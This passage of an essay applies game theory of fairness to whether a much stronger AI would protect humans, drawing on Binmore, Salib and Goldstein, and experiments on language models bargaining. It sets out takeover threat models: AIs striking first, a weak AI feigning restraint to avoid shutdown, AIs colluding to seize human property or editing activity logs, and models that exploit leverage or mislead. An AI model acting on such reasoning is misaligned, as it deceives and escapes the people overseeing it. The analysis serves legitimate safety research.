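The foragers in most of Binmore's examples ate their food within a few days. Farmers and manufacturers have to save and invest, and a norm of immediate sharing could give them little reason to do either. Binmore accepts that later cultures overrode some of the foragers' dispositions and became more productive as a result. Ślepowroński asks why reformers should want to reverse this, and complains that Binmore never says whether his proposal means higher taxes, different public services or something else.

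Binmore could reply that he wants reformers to use the same procedure as foragers, and that this procedure can lead to different shares. This answers the worry about investment, since people behind the veil would take future production into account. But the procedure needs a common standard for comparing people's gains, and the citizens of a large country may not have one.

Ślepowroński also objects that Binmore recommends fairness without comparing it with other ways of coordinating. In an emergency, a commander can give orders faster than people can agree on what is fair. Markets coordinate millions of strangers through prices. If frost destroys a coffee crop, the price rises and people drink less coffee, even if they know nothing about the frost and have never imagined being a coffee grower. People also copy those with high prestige, and states deter one another with threats.

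Binmore does allow that leaders and open bargaining can take the place of fairness. Still, Ślepowroński is right that someone who recommends wider use of fairness should show where it would do better than these alternatives. The alternatives won't always do better, because markets and hierarchies leave some questions of distribution open. Prices depend on who owned what to begin with, and a commander who can organise a rescue quickly may still share out the relief supplies in a way that people resent.

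Ślepowroński therefore proposes that local communities and professional associations use fairness to decide who may use a shared resource and what each user owes, while higher authorities look after large public goods, basic liberties and the right to leave. He draws on Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources, in which reciprocity operates alongside monitoring and gradually increasing penalties. He also warns that local fairness could entrench something like a caste system. Binmore's theory gives good reason to take this danger seriously, since it implies that a weak member's share will come to reflect how little he or she could get elsewhere, and a right to leave helps such a member only if there is somewhere better to go.

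## Whether the theory gives a powerful AI reason to protect humans

Humans living alongside a much stronger AI would be in the position of that weak member, with nowhere better to go. One argument is that the AI would protect them anyway. No AI can be sure how powerful it will be in future, because its developer may replace it or a rival may build something stronger. If it had to choose rules for how the strong treat the weak without knowing which it would be, it would choose rules that protect the weak. So it should keep to those rules now, while it is strong and humans are weak.

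This argument mixes real uncertainty with pretended uncertainty. The AI may lose its position, much as a forager may come home hungry, but it knows that it will never turn out to be a human. A self-interested AI has a reason to respond only to the real risk, by insuring itself against losing its position.

When Adam shares his food, he feeds the person who will feed him tomorrow. An AI that spared humans would later need protection from whatever had overtaken it, and humans would be too weak to provide that. The repayment would have to come from the newer system, which would need to know how the older one had behaved and have its own reason to repay it. It might have one if it also expected to be overtaken, and if each system in the line expected the next to punish anyone who had mistreated the weak. Such a convention could sustain itself, but so could one that protects only AIs that have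 been overtaken, and that would require less of the strong.

### Would Binmore's conditions hold?

Binmore's theory explains cooperation among people who interact repeatedly, can see what the others do and can punish anyone who cheats. Humans and AI systems interact often enough, but the folk theorem also assumes that nobody can end the game, and an AI that could seize control in one move could end it. The AI would then lose all its future dealings with humans, which would deter it only if it expected many such dealings and valued them.

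An AI that is more likely to lose its position would want insurance more, but it also has less to fear from humans ending the relationship. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out that software companies routinely replace old versions of their products. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months has little future to lose, so its discount factor is low, unless it cares about what happens after it is gone.

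Humans can observe an AI in some ways that foragers could not observe each other. They can record everything it writes, copy the AI, and put the copies through the same situation a thousand times. But a fast AI produces far more work than people can read. Outside reviewers may also have to rely on the developer's own account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Still, the players don't have to see everything. Skyrms notes that Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994 that a version of the folk theorem holds when everyone sees only a noisy public signal of what the others did, within limits on the noise. A log of the AI's actions could be such a signal, unless the AI can edit it. Salib and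 Goldstein would deny AIs a general right to privacy, partly because an AI could use it to develop new abilities unseen. They add that conflict is more likely when the two sides cannot judge each other's strength.

At present humans can punish an AI or withhold what it needs, since they own the computers, the power stations and the money. They can also shut it down or retrain it. They may lose these powers if AIs come to run the computers and power stations.

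Binmore also argues that fairness was necessary because there was no dominant leader. A much stronger AI would be such a leader, and nothing in his theory implies that such a leader would be benign.

Adam and Eve also need a common rate for weighing his gains against hers. An AI that has learned from human writing probably knows the rates people use with one another, and could predict how a family will share a meal. But people have no settled rate between themselves and an AI, and Binmore thinks such rates develop through long practice within one society. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. Someone behind the veil would have to decide whether they would rather be that AI with a thousand new primes or a tired nurse with a day off, and if two people disagreed, they would have no custom for settling it.

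### Understanding people without caring about them

Suppose an AI agreed, while it was still weak, to rules that protect the weak. In Binmore's theory, the agreement gives the AI no reason to keep the rules once it is strong. Humans also could not learn much about the AI's plans from the agreement. Like Adam in the Stag Hunt, a weak AI gains by promising restraint whatever it intends to do, because the promise makes humans less likely to shut it down.

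Being good at imagining human lives doesn't make an AI kind, either. Empathetic preferences require empathy but not sympathy, and a hard bargainer can use empathy to get more. In the ultimatum game, suppose Adam proposes how to split $10, and Eve's lowest acceptable share is equally likely to be $2, $3, $4 or $5. If he can't tell which, he does best to offer $5, which she always accepts. An offer of $4 leaves him $6 three times in four, or $4.50 on average, and smaller offers do worse. If he understands her well enough to know her limit, he offers exactly that. His average then rises from $5 to $6.50 and hers falls from $5 to $3.50, although she is as free to refuse as before.

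If an AI needed humans less each year, humans would get a smaller share, and people's idea of a fair share would probably shrink later. This happened to Eve in the Meeting Game when Adam made new friends. She first got less, and over time people came to think she was owed less.

Salib and Goldstein give an example in which humans are the strong party. Many animals can suffer, yet factory farming is legal and common, and many shoppers will pay only a little to prevent the suffering. The animals cannot bargain or retaliate, so a theory of fairness as a balance of power gives people no reason to treat them better. Some people treat animals well anyway, because they care about them.

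### Language models in fairness games

Experiments with language models can show whether AI systems have picked up people's habits of fairness, and whether they exploit an advantage when they have one. People's choices in classic games provide a benchmark. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes an ultimatum game with 100 tokens, in which people typically offer 40 to 50. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, people typically give 20 to 30, so some of their generosity in the ultimatum game seems to come from fear of a refusal. Models from different companies and generations play competitive games in much the same way but differ in how they cooperate, so learning from human writing doesn't seem to give every model the same standard of fairness.

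A model that offers 45 may only be repeating its training data, since people have written a great deal about these games. One way to test this is to change the incentives. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes prompts for a dictator game in which the other player receives $4 for every dollar the model gives up, and for an ultimatum game in which the model either proposes a division or states the smallest offer it would accept. A model that responds to incentives should offer more when the other player can refuse. One that gives weight to the total payoff should give more when the other player receives more than it gives up. If a model offered the same amount every time, imitation would be the likelier explanation.

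*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) provides better evidence of imitation. Models haggled as buyers and sellers in six scenarios. A strong party had a good alternative to the deal and little time pressure, and a weak party had the reverse. The models largely ignored these differences. Weak sellers still opened very high, at about $235,000 for models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. Models conceded more when they were strong than when they were weak, the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. OpenAI's o4-mini, playing the buyer, made its largest concessions in the scenario that gave it the advantage. Only the small GPT-4.1-nano held out more firmly when strong, scoring 0.71 on a rigidity index compared with 0.54 when weak.

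These models seem to have learned how people talk when they haggle without learning that leverage can get them a better deal. A model that doesn't recognize its power may start using it once it does, so their behavior gives no reason to expect restraint. The models date from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

Other experiments matched strong models with weaker ones. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got an average payoff of 83.35 as the proposer against GPT-4.1 mini in an ultimatum game with several rounds of offers. Other models got noticeably less as proposers, so Gemini's success came from skill as well as the role.

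*When Agents Lie* (2026) reports similar gaps in groups where one family of models was in the minority. One of the games was the diner's dilemma, in which people split a restaurant bill equally and each is tempted to order something expensive. The table shows average points across three versions of the game.

| Minority | Majority | Minority's points | Minority's lead over the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
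| Claude | GPT | 2.00 in each version | 0 |
| Claude | Llama | 4.33 to 5.99 | 3.09 to 4.04 |
| Llama | Claude | −0.10 to 0.64 | −2.77 to −2.60 |

Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models scored evenly against each other, while Claude did far better than Meta's Llama models whichever was in the minority. The models seem to have responded to what the other side would let them take. But the pattern has exceptions. In one version of a game about going to a bar that is only pleasant when it isn't crowded, a Llama minority finished about 7 points ahead of a Claude majority.

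*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had models bargain over supply contracts when each side had private information. More capable models created more value, but how the two sides divided it depended heavily on which companies had made the models. The bargaining style of a company's models could outweigh a difference in capability. So developers have some influence over how hard their models bargain, at least for now.

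*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) provides the clearest evidence about incentives. Researchers rewarded models for their payoffs in bargaining, and the models became stronger bargainers but less honest. When buyers and sellers were trained together, they bargained aggressively, in a way that favoured sellers and left the two sides with less in total than untrained models got. Binmore thinks people learned fairness through a process that also rewarded success, but they dealt for years with the same partners, who remembered past dealings. Rewarding a model for its payoff in each bargain won't necessarily teach it fairness.

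*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gave models unequal authority in simulated societies. Its case studies include agents that exploited their position or misled others with false information. All the participants were language models, as in most of these experiments, and the stakes were points. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how models bargain than of what one would do if it could really take over.

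### Cooperation without kindness

The theory's one great attraction here is that it doesn't depend on the strong party being kind. Its mathematics would apply just as well to a society of robots, and Skyrms thinks precise results about repeated games are most likely to be found for populations of artificial agents. An AI with goals quite unlike ours could therefore treat humans well for as long as it gained by doing so.

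Salib and Goldstein mention the cleaner fish that swim into predators' mouths to eat debris off their teeth. The predator could swallow the cleaner, but regular cleaning is worth more to it than one small meal, and it can't take the cleaning by force. The cleaner is like the weak party in the helping game when that party's service is valuable and hard to seize.

The theory also suggests that humans should keep something that an AI wants and cannot easily take, as well as the means to see what it is doing. Binmore writes that "trust cannot be taken on trust" and advises reformers to find out why trusting people makes sense in some situations, then try to create more of those situations. With AI, this might mean keeping chip factories and power supplies under separate human control, or employing inspectors who don't rely on the AI's own reports. Such measures would work only until the AI could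 get round them.

### Legal rights and mutual gains

Salib and Goldstein propose granting AIs certain legal rights so that they benefit from peace. Their proposal concerns AIs that plan ahead, have goals that conflict with ours, and might defeat humanity but could not be sure of it. Under present law, such an AI is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it with the backing of the police and the courts. So the AI has a reason to strike first, and humans have a reason to shut it down before it can. The result is a Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with the AI's payoff first.

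| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

"Attacking" means permanently stopping the other side from pursuing its goals, so retraining the AI counts as an attack by humans. Threatening to punish an AI in this position doesn't deter it, because it already expects the worst possible outcome.

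A law against deleting AIs would not reliably help. Suppose humans may still make the AI work for them but have to treat it a little better, which moves 1,500 from them to the AI. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. Humans get 3,500, more than they would get by leaving it alone. But this arrangement fails if a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, so they would do better to leave it alone, and it would then attack. The AI also has little reason to believe a promise that humans would gain by breaking.

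Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the courts make cheating unprofitable. Either side can still gain 5,000 by attacking at any time, but this ends all trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001 from trade, so both do better by keeping the peace.

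This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would, in general, just mean that peace needed more exchanges to become the better choice. That is true only if the players are extremely patient. With a discount factor of δ, even an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994.

| δ from one exchange to the next | Value of trading for ever | Exchanges needed to beat 5,000 |
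|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 1,667 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | no number is enough |

If exchanges happen every few minutes, δ could easily be that high. The AI's incentive depends on how much it gains from trade over the period it cares about, compared with everything it could seize, and a powerful AI could seize a great deal.

Trade must also have no foreseeable end, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Suppose both sides know that humans will have nothing left to sell after a certain date. Once fewer than 1,667 exchanges remain, attacking yields more than trading, and each side has a reason to strike first.

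Whether a powerful AI has reason to protect humans depends a lot on whether human work stays valuable. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to become better than humans at everything eventually, but they think trade could continue because of comparative advantage. For example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Doing her own taxes would take half an hour and cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty needs a whole hour but charges $300, so Alice saves $200 by hiring her. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay humans to look after its machines, since humans don't run on chips. But if it were short of energy, humans would be using up what it needed, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would have a strong incentive to take the energy and let humans starve.

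Comparative advantage means that Alice gains more by hiring Betty than by ignoring her, but she might gain even more by robbing her. If Alice could take over Betty's office and earn $250 from it in the same hour, she would be $50 better off, even after losing the $200 she saves by hiring Betty. The law stops Alice, but it can stop an AI only if someone can make the AI obey.

Salib and Goldstein see part of this problem. They don't suggest a contract in which each side promises not to attack, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. They think courts could still enforce small contracts. In Binmore's view, however, judges and police are players in the game too, so even small contracts depend on a balance of power that keeps the courts running.

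When trade is worth more than an attack, the situation is a Stag Hunt in which peace and war are both equilibria. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights would help both sides settle on peace, by showing the AI that humans expect to gain from peace. This argument is close to Binmore's idea that laws are conventions for selecting an equilibrium, and it seems to be the strongest part of their case. It works best while neither side is sure of winning. If humans expect the AI to become far stronger, they have a reason to attack now, and the AI has a reason to expect that attack. For the same reason, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs the right to improve or copy themselves freely.

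Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies differed far less in power than humans and a much stronger AI would.

### Would several AIs keep one another in check?

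Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player. They suggest this might be accurate at first, because copies of one system could share its goals and act together. But if several AIs with different goals existed, they might enforce rules on one another that humans could not enforce.

Suppose three AIs each gain 10 a round from dealing with the others, and each could seize human property worth 20. If the other two would refuse to deal with an AI that did this, it would gain 20 once and lose 10 in every later round. It would leave the property alone if its discount factor δ were at least 2/3, and humans would then be safe even without any power of their own.

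But the other two AIs need a reason to object. If all three seize human property at the same time, each gains 20 and goes on dealing with the others as before. Sparing humans and seizing their property together are both equilibria, but all three AIs prefer the second, in which humans lose everything. The AIs have a common interest in sparing humans only if humans contribute something. If human work is worth 3 a round to each AI and would stop after a seizure, sparing humans is better for all three when δ is at least about 0.87.

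The AIs might also object because they prefer fair outcomes. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes a game that can test for this, in which an observer watches a dictator divide some tokens and can pay to reduce the dictator's payoff. Models differ so much in how they cooperate that it would be rash to count on all of them to accept a loss to defend humans.

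Rivalry between AIs gives them a more dependable reason to protect humans. Each AI may worry that a rival would become dangerous by taking humans' resources, and may defend humans to prevent this, as a great power sometimes defends a small neighbour. That protection would last until the rivals agreed on how to divide those resources.

Another hope is that AIs will want rules of property for their own dealings and will find it simplest to include humans in them. They might, but a society can have such rules and still exclude some people from their protection. Courts in slave-owning societies protected each owner's property, including enslaved people, from other owners.

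### Agents that read each other's code

AIs may find it easier to make agreements with one another because programs might have inner commitments that others can see, which Binmore doubts people have. Skyrms mentions a 2019 paper by the mathematician Andrew Critch about artificial agents that can read each other's source code, and calls its results "quite surprising".

A program for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma once could read the other player's program and search for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will play dove against it. It would play dove if it found a proof and hawk otherwise. When two copies of this program meet, both play dove, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's.

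The explanation is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a system of proof can show that some statement would be true if the system could prove it, then the system can prove the statement. If a short enough proof of "both programs play dove" existed, both programs would find it and play dove, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement. Critch showed that this reasoning still works for programs that can search only proofs of limited length, as long as the limit is high enough.

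With Binmore's payoffs, the two programs get 2 each, even though they will never meet again and no court enforces cooperation. A program can't do better by cheating. If it is going to play hawk, no valid proof can show that it will play dove, so the other program plays hawk too and the cheat gets 1.

This could supply the commitment that the original position lacks. An AI might agree to protect the weak and then show everyone a program that was bound to do so. For now, nobody can read a language model in this way, because it consists of billions of numbers and no one knows how to prove from them what the model will do in a new situation. Someone would also have to check that the AI was running the program it had shown and could not rewrite it later. Humans have no source code to show in return. If AIs could make such commitments to one another but not to humans, they would find it easier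 to combine against us.

An AI also needs a reason to commit itself. The program in the example plays dove only when it can prove that the other will do the same, which gives the other program a reason to cooperate. An AI that was already far stronger than humans would gain little by committing itself, because humans could not do much to it either way. It would have more to gain while it was still weak, because humans could then refuse to give it more computing power or wider access until they could verify how it would behave later.
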